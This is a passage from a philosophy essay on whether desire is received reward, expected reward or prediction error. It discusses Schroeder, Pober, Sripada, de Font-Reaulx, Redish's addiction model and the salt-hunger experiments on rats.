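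Daswani and Leike compared their definition with the smartphone data, but the result was inconclusive. For the median person, their model accounted for 41% of the variation in happiness, Rutledge and colleagues' for 47%, and a model that used only accumulated reward for 46%. Daswani and Leike explain that the expected reward in this task was close to zero, so reward and prediction error were nearly the same. A model's overall fit to these data is therefore weak evidence about which of the two matters. The experiment with hidden outcomes provides stronger evidence because it varied reward and prediction error separately.

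Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, also tentatively assigns pleasure to reward. He points out that after training, dopamine spikes at the cue, but in our own experience the main pleasure of a reward comes from consuming it. He suggests that r produces liking when it becomes conscious, that δ drives learning, and that wanting may come from the learned inclinations to act. He also observes that the parts of the brain that amplify liking differ from those involved in learning. On his view, dopamine has a reputation as a pleasure chemical because a large, unexpected reward increases both r and δ.

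| | Received reward (r) | Prediction error (δ) |
|---|---|---|
| Schroeder | What a desire's standing link supplies | Pleasure and displeasure |
| Daswani and Leike | Pleasure | Happiness |
| Tomasik | Liking | Learning |

These proposals differ most over a completely predictable life. If someone in Nora's position always gets exactly the tea she expects, Schroeder's theory implies that her desire is satisfied every day but she feels no pleasure. Daswani and Leike would say she has pleasure without happiness, and Tomasik would say she likes every cup.

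### Pleasures that come as no surprise

Tomasik's description of Nora seems the most natural, and it is close to an objection Katz makes to Schroeder. Katz complains that Schroeder's book doesn't discuss fully expected pleasures or the pleasure of being in a relaxed mood. Nothing seems to be going better than expected in either case. A woman can enjoy a hot bath for half an hour, long after she has come to expect the warmth.

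Schroeder has a partial reply, because he distinguishes what people believe from what they expect at "gut level". As Pober explains, gut-level expectations are how people feel the reward system's own predictions, and they can differ from beliefs. A woman may be certain that her friend's plane has landed and still feel a rush of pleasure when he walks through the gate, because her reward system's predictions hadn't fully adjusted to what she knew.

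This helps with an event that happens once or twice, but not with Nora's tea, because her reward system has had a hundred cups to learn from. By that stage of learning, most of the neurons recorded in Schultz and colleagues' monkeys had stopped responding to juice, and it would be surprising if the monkeys had stopped enjoying it.

Schroeder could instead return to his 2001 baseline. If pleasure measures improvement on the average of the recent past, then tea after a tealess afternoon is an improvement, even if Nora confidently expected it. But this would separate pleasure from the dopamine signal, which responds weakly or not at all to expected tea. It also wouldn't explain the pleasure of the relaxed mood or of the later part of a long bath, because the average eventually rises to match the current experience.

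The certain rewards in Rutledge and colleagues' experiment raised people's happiness, but this isn't clear additional evidence against him. Although someone who chooses a certain £1 is hardly surprised to get it, the offer was new on each trial, so there would have been a positive error when it appeared. A clean test would need rewards that people could foresee long before the trial began.

Katz's objection therefore seems right about pleasure, but Schroeder can accept it and keep his theory of desire. The standing link to r would still exist if pleasure corresponded to r, or if it depended on both reward and expectation. Pleasure would also remain an effect of desire, as Schroeder wants, because the link helps to produce r.

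If every reward produced pleasure in proportion to r, however, anyone with the link from representing tea to reward would also be disposed to enjoy tea whenever she seemed to have it. A pleasure-based theory and the reward theory would then attribute the same desires to her. They could still disagree about a creature that learned from reward and felt nothing, or about Berridge and Valenstein's rats, which ate without any sign of liking the food. But Schroeder would lose the more everyday example he gets by assigning the error to pleasure, in which Nora wants her hundredth cup as much as her first and enjoys it less.

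### Ordinary rewards and the hungry child

Katz's complaint that Schroeder conflates two senses of "reward" also applies to one of Tan's arguments. Tan imagines that Yuko tries to reward her girlfriend for getting into graduate school by giving her tickets to hike the Inca Trail. If the girlfriend secretly hates heat and humidity, Yuko hasn't rewarded her. Tan concludes that it is intuitive to identify desiring something with constituting it as a reward.

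The example shows that an ordinary reward should be something its recipient wants. But according to Katz, common sense holds that ordinary rewards change what people do by making them consciously expect similar rewards for similar behaviour. Reinforcement doesn't require this expectation. We can therefore infer little from the tickets about what drives reinforcement, and the reward theorist should instead argue that action, pleasure and learning have a common cause. That argument supports locating desires in the reward system but doesn't establish whether r or δ constitutes desire, so Schroeder also needs the argument from cues.

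A more serious problem is that Schroeder treats the desire for food as merely instrumental because it varies with appetite. Katz notes that food appears near the beginning of the book as a standard example of something people desire, and that Schroeder reclassifies it only near the end. Katz accepts that certain states in the hypothalamus serve to maintain bodily balance, but does not accept that bodily balance is what the hungry child wants.

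The argument from cues supports the same conclusion, even if we ignore changes in appetite. Pober cites Roy Wise's example of a banana. Its yellow skin comes to predict reward because the animal has learned to expect the taste of the fruit and its effects after swallowing. The skin is therefore a cue, like the tone. But the taste might be a cue too, if it contributes to the learning signal only because of those later effects. By Schroeder's test, the animal would then want the effects and not the taste.

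It would be strange to call the child's desire for the roll instrumental on these grounds. Arpaly and Schroeder say that instrumental desires come from intrinsic desires plus beliefs, and a small child has no beliefs about blood sugar. The learned value of the roll might take the place of a belief, but Pober warns against equating cues with instrumental desires. Eating a roll raises blood sugar, whereas a tone only indicates that juice is coming. The temporal-difference formula doesn't distinguish a means from a sign, since both contribute through V(s′).

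A reward theorist can avoid some of the trouble by saying that the child has a standing link from representing a roll to r, and that hunger sets how much reward the link supplies. The desire for food could then be intrinsic even though its effects come and go. But it would no longer have a single fixed strength, as Schroeder's account of standing desires suggests it has.

Whether the taste itself passes Schroeder's test is a factual question. If rolls stopped nourishing the child and their taste gradually stopped contributing to the learning signal, Schroeder would be right that the child had never wanted the taste for its own sake. But many people still like sugar-free cola after drinking it for years, which is some reason to expect that at least sweetness would pass.

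## The case for expected reward as a third candidate

The link to received reward explains why Nora still wants her hundredth cup of tea, but she gets the reward only when she drinks it, so something earlier must have made her go to the kettle. Pober thinks it was expected reward, and that her desire is a state of the part of the reward system that handles expectations. On his Revised Reward Theory, to desire P is to expect, through the reward system and not just as a belief, that P will be rewarding.

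On this theory, a standing desire for P is the reward system's readiness to respond to cues for P. A monkey wants juice if its reward system responds to signs that juice is coming, such as a light. The light triggers the response, but the desire is for juice because the light predicts juice. Pober therefore avoids the odd result that a trained animal stops wanting juice and starts wanting the light. Unlike the prediction error, expected reward also doesn't fade with familiarity.

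Pober's theory and the reward view attribute mostly the same desires. But for someone to desire tea, Pober also requires that her brain associate tea with some cue for it. His theory therefore excludes desires for things that would reward her but that no cue yet leads her reward system to expect.

### Marge and Homer

Pober uses two cases to illustrate the difference. Marge has never tasted frog legs, and the thought of eating them disgusts her. At a dinner party she tries some to avoid upsetting her host, loves them, and orders them from then on. Homer remembers loving Milky Way bars as a child. He buys one on a whim, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it much too sweet.

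| | Reward expected | Reward received | Did they want it beforehand, on the reward view? | On the expected-reward view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marge | None | High | Yes | No |
| Homer | High | None | No | Yes |

Pober finds the reward view's answers quite wrong. It seems to him that Homer very much wanted the Milky Way, and that Marge formed a desire for frog legs only after she tasted them.

But he doesn't think the cases refute the reward view, because its defenders can reply that Marge and Homer were wrong about what they wanted. Perhaps Marge had always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Homer wanted a certain taste, and wrongly believed that the bar would still provide it. People do make mistakes like this. Lusson (2025) argues in *Learning from acquired desires* that when we acquire desires through experience, we often don't know which feature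 of a thing we want.

The reply is better than Pober suggests. If Homer wants a taste and believes the Milky Way will give it to him, he also wants the Milky Way as a means to that taste. A reward theorist can therefore agree that he wanted the Milky Way. Schroeder's definition also requires that someone who desires P be able to represent P. If frog legs taste like nothing Marge has ever eaten, she may have been unable to represent that taste before the party, in which case she didn't yet want it.

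But suppose only Homer's palate has changed. The recipe is the same, and he remembers the taste perfectly. He gets exactly the taste he wanted, and he doesn't enjoy it. The reward theorist has to say that Homer never wanted that taste as an adult and instead wanted something vaguer, such as a treat. It is more natural to say that he wanted the taste and that it disappointed him.

Homer is also a problem for Pober's account of standing desires, which requires the cues to predict something directly rewarding. Milky Ways no longer reward Homer, so on a strict reading he has no standing desire for one, although he expects it to be rewarding. Pober could require only that the bar was rewarding when Homer learned about it, but that would still exclude a child who smells coffee for the first time, expects it to taste wonderful and finds it bitter. It would be simpler to drop the requirement and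 let the expectation determine what the desire is for.

### The timing argument

Pober's main argument doesn't depend on anyone's intuitions about frog legs. It can be set out in seven steps.

1. Desires are states of the reward system, because that system does what desires do. (Arpaly and Schroeder agree.)
2. The most typical thing a desire does is to make someone try to get its object, and she has to try before she has it.
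3. The reward system registers the received reward from an object only when she gets or consumes the object.
4. It registers the expected reward as soon as the prospect of getting the object comes to mind.
5. So the state that moves her to act, which is her occurrent desire, is activity in the part of the system that handles expected reward.
6. An occurrent desire is a standing desire switched on, much as a lit bulb is the same bulb that was dark a moment ago.
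7. So her standing desire is also a state of the part that handles expected reward.

Step 5 assumes that expected reward guides an animal when it acts, which is true of only some learners. As Sripada (2026) points out in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, an actor-critic learner uses value only while it is learning. When Barto's learner presses a bar, it follows a tendency in its actor, and it uses the critic's estimate of value only afterwards, to learn.

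A related family of algorithms, policy-gradient methods, adjusts action tendencies directly according to how much reward follows. In Sripada's example, such a learner plays rock, paper, scissors and ends up choosing each move a third of the time, but those proportions don't indicate how good any move is. In *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, Fox and Loewenstein (2025) accept that these methods don't use an explicit representation of value to act, but deny that they are free of value.

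For learners like these, the timing argument would identify the occurrent desire with a tendency to act, which would bring back something like the action-based theory that reward theorists meant to replace. Pober's argument works better for decisions where someone compares what she expects from several options. Sripada thinks people often decide this way, but also that the brain has several systems for guiding action, some of which work more like the actor. So the argument applies to some of what people do, but perhaps not to their most routine behaviour.

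Even where step 5 holds, the move from occurrent to standing desires in steps 6 and 7 is doubtful, because one state can explain another without being the same kind of state. Suppose a shop pays its staff commission at the end of each month. They work hard before payday because they expect the money, and they expect it because the commission scheme is already in force. Similarly, Nora's standing link from tea to reward could explain why her reward system expects reward from tea, and this expectation could make her go to the kettle. A reward theorist could call the link her standing desire and the expectation her occurrent one.

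Homer's case is a problem for this reply. If the shop ended its scheme without telling anyone, the staff would keep working hard for a while. Homer is in their position, since Milky Ways no longer reward him but he still expects them to. If he had a standing desire for a Milky Way that morning, the desire can't have been a link from the bar to reward, because that link no longer existed.

### Rewards that someone only imagines

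People can also work out what to expect by thinking about an outcome, and this makes step 3 less secure. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives a formula for the value of an outcome, o, to someone who has a model of how the world works:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the intrinsic value of the outcome o. The impact is the difference that o makes to the expected value of a further outcome x, and the sum adds up these differences.

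In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine. Suppose that flu is worth −10 to her, that staying well is worth 0, and that the vaccine lowers her chance of flu from 30% to 10%. Her expected value with respect to flu is −1 with the vaccine and −3 without it, so the impact is 2. If the injection also gives her a sore arm, r(o) might be −0.5, which would make the total value of being vaccinated 1.5.

Miriam can do this calculation before she has had either the injection or the flu, so r(o) can't be a reward she has already received. It depends on how she would evaluate the outcome if it happened, and it contributes to her decision.

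The same may be true of Nora and her tea. Schroeder's formula concerns representations of tea in general, which can include imagining it. So a single standing link could produce a reward when she drinks real tea and an expectation of reward when she imagines drinking it. Her brain would have to treat the two cases differently, or she could satisfy her thirst by imagining tea. But if the link can be active in both ways, the timing of her occurrent desire doesn't show which part of the reward system her standing desire belongs to.

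Miriam's case also shows why the expected-reward view can't identify intrinsic desire with total value. Being vaccinated has a positive value for her, but she doesn't want it for its own sake. As de Font-Reaulx observes, someone who inferred from her choice that she finds vaccination rewarding would misdescribe her. To find her intrinsic desires, the expected-reward theorist has to consider only the reward she expects from the outcome itself, leaving out the impacts.

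This expectation also has to be conditional. A prisoner may badly want freedom while being certain he will never get it. Since he predicts no reward from freedom, it adds nothing to the value he gives his present state. He can still expect that freedom *would* reward him if he got it, and Pober's definition is more plausible if we read it this way.

After both adjustments, the two views are much closer. On the reward view, whether someone desires P depends on whether P would reward her, while on the expected-reward view it depends on her reward system's estimate of that. They disagree only when the estimate is missing, as with Marge, or wrong, as with Homer.

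### Can a desire be mistaken?

Arpaly and Schroeder considered identifying desires with expected reward but rejected the idea because predictions can be true or false and desires can't. If the expected-reward system makes predictions, they write, "it is impossible to see it as instantiating desires". The received-reward system doesn't face this objection. On their account, it can't misrepresent how much reward an animal is getting, because its activity makes it the case that the animal is getting that much.

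The case for expected reward relies on an idea that philosophers call direction of fit. If a belief doesn't match the world, we should change the belief, but if a desire doesn't match, nothing is wrong with the desire, and we should change the world if we can.

Pober replies with a distinction drawn by the philosopher Bence Nanay. Intrinsic direction of fit concerns how a mental state represents something, while extrinsic direction of fit concerns how we use the state. Suppose someone both believes and desires that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. The two states have the same content, which is true if the sun shines. If the sky is grey, she should give up the belief but act on the desire, by turning on a machine that controlled the weather if she had one. So beliefs and desires differ only in extrinsic direction of fit, and a desire could have the content of a prediction. Schroeder himself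 holds that beliefs and desires get their content from the same capacities for representation.

This answers the general point about truth, but the Boston case differs from the one Pober needs. The content of the desire is that it will be sunny, whereas the reward system predicts that sunshine will be rewarding. If the sun comes out and she doesn't enjoy it at all, the prediction was false, but she has still got what she wanted, as Homer did when he got his Milky Way.

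Pober adds that we shouldn't use a desire in the way we use a predictive belief. But a temporal-difference learner revises its expectations to fit the rewards it gets. After one disappointing bar, Homer's expected reward from the next will be lower. The same expectation had earlier made him try to get a bar. So expected reward seems to have both extrinsic directions of fit, since it changes to match the world and also leads the animal to change the world.

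That might be an accurate description of desire. Someone who longs for a job, gets it and finds it dull may well say she was wrong to want it, and may stop wanting jobs like it. The expected-reward view makes sense of her remark, since her desire contained a mistake about how rewarding the job would be. On the reward view, she would have to say she never wanted the job for its own sake.

Carruthers also thinks that desires can be correct or incorrect, for reasons independent of Pober's theory. On his view, to desire something is to represent it with some degree of pleasure built in. When we consider a course of action, we imagine the outcome, and parts of the brain that evaluate things respond with pleasure or displeasure. This response represents the outcome's adaptive value, roughly how good it is for the organism biologically, and it can misrepresent that value.

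The evidence for this is that pleasure carries information about adaptive value, and that this information explains pleasure's role in decisions and learning. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, defends the account against a rival on which pleasure is a kind of command, "more of this!". He argues that an emotion or felt desire includes urges to act, but that the brain produces them separately from the pleasure. Fear of a bear, for example, sets off preparations to run as soon as the brain appraises the bear as dangerous. Only these urges, and the intentions we form after deciding, are supposed to make the world fit them.

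Carruthers supports Pober's conclusion that desires can misrepresent, but they disagree about what makes a desire correct. On Pober's theory, someone who wants a sugar-free cola and then enjoys it has made no mistake, because her reward system predicted a reward and got one. On Carruthers's theory, she may have made a mistake, if the pleasure represents the drink as providing energy that it lacks.

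Arpaly and Schroeder's claim that desires are neither true nor false is contested outside neuroscience too. McCormack (2023) compares two theories that conflict with it because they allow desires to be mistaken. Alex Gregory defends the first, on which to desire to do something is to believe that one has a reason to do it. On the second, a desire presents an action as good, much as a visual experience presents a wall as white. The objection from truth therefore gives Arpaly and Schroeder little independent reason to prefer received reward.

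### Valuationism

Expected reward is central to valuationism, a broader theory that Sripada set out in 2025 in *The Valuationist Model of Human Agent Architecture*. According to valuationism, minds contain simple representations of expected value that steer behaviour. These representations don't require concepts, so animals can have them too.

In the 2026 article, Sripada reviews the evidence that people compare options on a single scale of value. Activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rises with the expected value of what someone is offered, whether that is food, money, attractive faces or moral outcomes, and it predicts what people will choose. Sripada also argues that without a common scale, the brain would need an unmanageable number of rules for trading one kind of good against another.

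This supports Pober's claim that expected reward moves people to act, but it doesn't show that expected reward determines what they want for its own sake. In a talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada assigns that role to the reward function, the rule that sets how much reward each outcome brings, and treats values only as predictions of reward.

In one of Sripada's examples, a learner gets reward from cheese and none from grapes. If it does not know which path leads where, it may set off towards the grapes. It then assigns a high expected value to a path that leads to grapes, even though it wanted cheese.

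Sripada also proposes how people come to want new things for their own sake, which the reward view needs to explain and the temporal-difference formula doesn't. For example, a boy watches a football team, the Detroit Lions, with his father. At first the innate rewards are his father's company and the displays of athleticism. Later the team itself becomes a source of reward, through a process Sripada calls attachment. As a first approximation, Sripada suggests that the brain infers a hidden cause behind several rewards that occur together. If something like this is right, a baby could come to want its mother's presence in the same way, because her presence would gain a new link to r and not just a higher V.

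### Reward as evidence

de Font-Reaulx departs further from the reward view. He begins with a puzzle about what reward could be in humans. It has to be simple enough to provide the signals that update our expectations, and it also has to be what we are ultimately trying to get. He argues that nothing in us does both jobs.

De Font-Reaulx objects to what he calls nativism, the view that reward is the signal that things like food, sex and injury innately produce. If it were true, he argues, people would pursue science or love only to get more of that signal. The best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced it directly, which researchers call wireheading. Yet we regard even mild versions of wireheading, such as compulsive doomscrolling, as pathological, and we can resist them when we reflect.

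These objections are strong against the claim that what people want is reward, but the reward view of desire doesn't imply that claim. Nora's link from representing tea to reward makes tea the thing she wants, and the button wouldn't get her any tea. Pober's theory is more vulnerable to the objections, because a person who had tried the button would presumably come to expect reward from pressing it. His definition then seems to imply that she wants to press it, or at least wants the stimulation. But that may be true, since rats will press a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons, and people often want things they wish they didn't want.

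According to another proposal, reward is the achievement of goals that people have acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. De Font-Reaulx objects that this leads to a regress. We seem to acquire new goals by learning, but to learn which goals to adopt, we need a standard for ranking results. On this proposal, goals provide that standard, so we would need an earlier goal to acquire each new one, and so on. Sripada's attachment process would stop the regress, because it starts from innate rewards.

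De Font-Reaulx's own solution is evidentialism, the view that reward signals are evidence about what he calls basic value, the quantity that our minds try to estimate and to get more of. He compares reward to the signals from the retina that help us judge how far away something is. Those signals change our estimate, but the estimate is of the distance, not of anything in the retina. A signal from a wireheading button would be like an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its cause. Other evidence can also change our estimate of basic value. For example, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories.

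A learner of this kind can still use the ordinary temporal-difference rule. De Font-Reaulx shows that, under standard assumptions, the learner's estimates will approach the true values if the reward signal is right on average. They won't if the signal is systematically misleading. Suppose that a doughnut has a basic value of −1, because what matters is healthy eating, but its sugar always produces a signal of 1. A learner that relied on this signal alone would settle on an estimate of 1, and eating more doughnuts would not correct it.

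It is unclear, though, what would make −1 the right figure. De Font-Reaulx says that basic value is defined by its role in the mind, and that we can explain the behaviour of someone who pursues holiness even if there is no such thing. He says it is a further question whether anything in the world makes our estimates accurate. But his answer to wireheading requires that something does, because the button's signal can mislead us only if there is some fact about basic value for us to get wrong.

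In the abstract of his dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, de Font-Reaulx goes further and says that rational agents don't determine the value of an option any more than they determine its weight. He also rejects the common view that reward signals are the same thing as pleasure. Carruthers, by contrast, thinks that pleasure itself drives the learning when it is greater or less than expected.

Evidentialism may favour Pober's verdict on Marge, since her reward system gives frog legs a high value only after she has had the evidence, but that depends on what the evidence is about. An online essay, *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, proposes that reward is the evidence from which we learn about *our own values*. In its example, someone tries escamoles, a Mexican dish of ant larvae, enjoys them, and concludes that they are good. If this person learned from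 the meal about values they already had, then in a sense they valued escamoles all along, and Marge valued frog legs, which is close to the reward view's answer.

### Whether it is still a reward theory

Pober's theory still counts as a reward theory, because the expectation he identifies with desire is an expectation of reward, which a learner builds up from the rewards it receives. In one respect, his theory fits the usual description better than Arpaly and Schroeder's does. Representing P as a reward sounds like something one could get wrong, as Homer did, but one can't be wrong in constituting P as a reward in their sense.

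Evidentialism is harder to classify. If value representations are estimates of something other than reward, then a desire based on them doesn't represent its object as a reward. On this view, reward explains how people acquire their desires, much as light explains how they form beliefs about the colour of a wall. De Font-Reaulx also concludes that nothing has terminal or instrumental value "full stop", because every motivational state tracks the same basic value. This would remove the distinction between intrinsic and instrumental desires that Arpaly and Schroeder set out to explain.

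Wanting may also have parts that neither signal captures. Aronowitz (2025), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that identifying our values with either expected value or intrinsic reward is incomplete, because our values also depend on how a mind divides up the possibilities. For example, a learner that doesn't distinguish fairly traded tea from other tea can't assign them different rewards or expect more from one of them, so caring about fair trade requires drawing that distinction first.

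## Two test cases: drug addiction and sudden salt hunger

Expectations usually adjust to match rewards. After another Milky Way or two, Homer will stop expecting much from them, and then he won't want one on either the reward view or the expected-reward view. Addictive drugs may keep expectations from matching rewards for much longer, because they act directly on the dopamine system. Sudden salt hunger also creates a mismatch, because it changes salt's value to an animal before the animal can learn about the change.

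### A surge that learning can't cancel

Juice affects a monkey's dopamine neurons only by way of its brain's assessment of the juice. Cocaine has a chemical short cut. It blocks the process that clears dopamine away after its release, so dopamine builds up however well the user predicted the drug. Nicotine and heroin raise dopamine less directly. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, represents this effect by adding a surge, D, to the prediction error:

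δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

Here "max" means the larger of the two quantities in the brackets, so the error from taking the drug can never be less than D. (Redish also discounts r, which makes no difference when γ is 1.)

Suppose a cue always comes just before a drug whose ordinary reward is 1, and D is 0.2. As in the juice example, α is 0.5, γ is 1 and nothing follows the drug. The last column of the table gives the value the cue would have if the drug were simply a reward of 1.2.

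| Use | Reward (r) | Value of cue before | Error at the drug | Value of cue after | Value after, if D were ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.2 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 1 | 10.65 | 0.2 | 10.75 | 1.2 |

On the fourth use, the first quantity in the formula is 1 − 1.05 + 0.2, or 0.15. That is less than D, so the error is 0.2. The error stays at 0.2 from then on, and each use adds 0.1 to the cue's value, although the reward is still 1.

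Simply adding D to the error wouldn't have this effect. Like the fixed amount k in the laser example, it would only make the drug a slightly better reward. (Redish says that the formula reduces to the ordinary one when D is 0. Strictly, the max then has to go, or a learner could never have a negative error.)

In Redish's simulations r was 1 and D only 0.025, so the learner at first took the drug for its ordinary reward, and the effect of D built up slowly. With the larger D in the table, the drug cue is worth more after 23 uses than a cue for a natural reward of 3, so the learner will tend to choose the drug over something three times as rewarding. A large enough alternative can still lead it to choose otherwise, just as people choose cocaine less often when the alternative is a larger sum of money. But the model implies that shifting the learner's choice gets harder with use.

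Redish thinks it "highly unlikely" that value really grows without limit, because the brain adapts to drugs. When he made dopamine 1% less effective after each use, the learner behaved much the same way but its values stayed finite.

### Do drug rewards resist blocking?

The model implies that a trained animal will have two dopamine surges, one at the cue and one at the drug. Researchers have found both in rats trained with cocaine. But Redish (2021) acknowledges in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* that the surges occur in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a more complicated pattern than the model suggests.

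A riskier prediction is that, if a drug always produces a positive error, an animal should learn about a second cue for the drug even when the first cue already predicts it fully. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found ordinary blocking, in which the first cue prevents learning about the second. In 2010, Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then took one lever away and reduced the dose from the other. On Redish's model, the remaining lever should have gained value, because even a small dose produces a positive error, but the results didn't fit this prediction.

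But cocaine may be a poor test. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, point out that cocaine makes dopamine neurons fire less while letting dopamine build up, whereas nicotine strengthens the brief bursts that seem to drive learning. They gave 134 rats either food or nicotine. Some rats spent ten days learning that one cue predicted the reward, then four days with a second cue added. For the comparison rats, only the second cue ever predicted the reward. Finally, the rats could press one lever to turn on the second cue or another that did nothing.

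Among the rats given food, those that already had a good predictor made 59% of their presses on the lever for the second cue, against 69% for the comparison rats, so the first cue had blocked learning about the second. With nicotine, the figures were 57% and 55%. A rat with no interest in the cue would score about 50%, so the comparison rats had barely learned about it. That left little learning to block, which makes the similar scores weak evidence that blocking was absent. The direct test of whether nicotine and food differed was also not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

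Jaffe and colleagues put more weight on the seven rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue. These rats made 74% of their presses for the second cue, compared with 50% for the lowest responders. High and low responders to food didn't differ. Redish says this is exactly what the model predicts, if it applies only to the minority of animals prone to addiction. That may be right, since most people who try a drug don't become addicted either, but seven rats are weak support for a prediction that failed with cocaine.

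*Disordered gambling* (2014) raises the broader problem that the model makes only drugs addictive, whereas people also seem to become addicted to gambling. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (2026) suggests that uncertainty could play the same role as the drug, because an unpredictable reward never stops producing errors. But unlike the value of a drug in Redish's model, the value of a gamble doesn't keep rising. If a gamble pays 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, its value settles near 1, and after that the errors of 1 and −1 balance out.

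Even if the model is wrong in its details, it describes a possible learner whose expectations move further from the rewards it receives as it gains experience. A theory of desire should specify what such a learner wants.

### How much the addict wants the drug

On the expected-reward view, the learner in the table wants the drug far more after 100 uses than after one, because the expected reward has risen from 0.6 to 10.75. On the reward view, the desire is as strong as the reward the drug supplies, which hasn't changed.

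On the prediction-error view, the strength of the addict's desire changes from moment to moment. The error is large when the cue appears unexpectedly, but only 0.2 when the addict takes the drug. A first-time user, whose error on taking the drug is 1.2, would want it six times as much as the addict does at that point. An addict who used at the same hour every day, with no surprising cues, would hardly want the drug.

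The reward view also has a difficulty, because in Redish's model the drug's contribution to the learning signal is no longer independent of expectation. After 100 uses, the learner's prediction error is 0.2 if it gets the drug and −10.75 if it doesn't, so the drug contributes 10.95 to the learning signal. If the strength of a desire is the size of this contribution, the desire has grown about ninefold since the first use, when the contribution was 1.2.

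A defender can reply that we should measure the contribution when the learner expects nothing, where it is still 1.2. This is reasonable, because most of the 10.95 reflects how bad it would be to miss an expected dose. But the theory doesn't need this extra condition for tea or juice.

The expected-reward view faces a different problem, because an animal may have more than one expectation about a drug. Redish describes experiments in which rats must press a lever once for the first dose of cocaine, twice for the second, four times for the third, and so on. Rats will work harder for cocaine than for saccharin on this schedule. Yet when Serge Ahmed's laboratory let the same rats choose between a cocaine lever and a saccharin lever, they reliably chose saccharin. Redish explains this by saying that a habit system controls the repeated pressing while a planning system makes the choice, and that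 the two systems value cocaine differently.

If so, the expected-reward view doesn't assign a single strength to a rat's desire for cocaine. Pober could say that the rat has two desires of different strengths. That wouldn't be a strange description of addicts, many of whom say they want to stop.

### Addiction and blame

Arpaly and Schroeder think addiction makes people less blameworthy for what they do to get drugs. On their account, whether someone deserves blame depends on the intrinsic desires behind her action and on what those desires reveal about her good or ill will. Pober presents their argument as follows.

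1. Addiction distorts expected reward, so that the addict's reward system keeps predicting more reward than the drug delivers. It doesn't distort received reward.
2. Intrinsic desires are states of the part of the system that handles received reward.
3. So the addict's motivation is "out of proportion" to how much she intrinsically desires the drug.
4. We should judge people by the content and strength of their intrinsic desires.
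5. So the addict is less blameworthy than someone whose equally strong motivation comes entirely from desire.

Suppose two men steal from their sisters with equal motivation, one to buy heroin and the other to buy a watch. The man who buys the watch wants it more than he wants to treat his sister well. The addict may not want heroin that much, because most of his motivation comes from a faulty prediction. His theft is therefore weaker evidence that he cares little for his sister.

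Pober rejects step 2. If desires are states of the part that handles expected reward, the addict's extra motivation is desire, and he simply wants heroin very much. Pober allows that there may be other reasons to blame the addict less.

The argument is doubtful even if step 2 is true. Suppose Homer steals a child's Milky Way. His reward system also predicts far more reward than the bar will deliver, so by the same reasoning most of his motivation isn't desire and we should blame him less. But overestimating how much you will enjoy something is a poor excuse for stealing it. Arpaly and Schroeder could answer that one bite will correct Homer's expectation, whereas no number of doses will correct the addict's. That difference does seem to matter, but it concerns what the addict can unlearn, and Pober can accept it as an excuse while still calling the motivation a desire.

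Addicts might also be excused because they lack control. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*, accept that people have little conscious control over their dopamine system, but don't think this means people can't control how it influences their actions. They compare it to perception, where we can't do much about how things look to us but can often decide how to act on it. If they are right, addiction could make self-control harder without making it impossible, and how much harder doesn't depend on which signal is desire.

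Step 1 is also less secure than it looks. Pober takes the evidence for it from Berridge and Robinson, and notes that he is translating their findings into terms they don't accept. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) conclude that dopamine is responsible for incentive salience, which makes things wanted, and not for the pleasure of rewards or for learning to predict them. In their incentive sensitisation theory of addiction, drugs make the dopamine system overreact to drug cues. The cues then cause more and more wanting, even if the addict likes the drug no better than before and predicts its effects correctly.

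This would undercut Pober's reply. If the extra motivation isn't an expectation of reward, it isn't desire on his theory either, and Arpaly and Schroeder's conclusion could be true even if Pober is right about what desires are.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested in 12 rats whether wanting can change without any new learning about reward. When one metal lever slid into the cage with a sound, a tube delivered a salt solution about three times as concentrated as seawater into the rat's mouth. Another lever, with a different sound, was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing.

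Over at least 50 pairings, the rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. Then one night Robinson and Berridge injected the rats, which had never been short of salt, with two drugs that mimic the effects of severe salt loss.

The next day the levers appeared again, but no solutions followed. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third lever, so the injections hadn't just made them more active or more interested in levers.

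Robinson and Berridge let the rats taste the salt only afterwards. The rats then made 40 times as many of the tongue and paw movements that indicate liking as on any earlier day. A few days later, when their salt levels had recovered, they partly went back to avoiding the lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution again.

Zhang and colleagues describe a similar effect with drinks. Rats that had tasted a bitter or sour liquid only when it was mixed with salt sought out the unsalted liquid once they were short of salt.

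### Why stored value predicts the wrong behaviour

Suppose the salt had a reward of −1 during training. After 50 pairings, a temporal-difference learner would give the salt lever a value of about −1. The injections don't change that value, because the learner updates it only after experiencing what follows the lever. So when the lever first reappears, the learner should avoid it. Even if it then tasted the salt and got a reward of 1, its prediction error would be 1 − (−1) = 2, and with a learning rate α of 0.5, the lever's value would rise only to 0.

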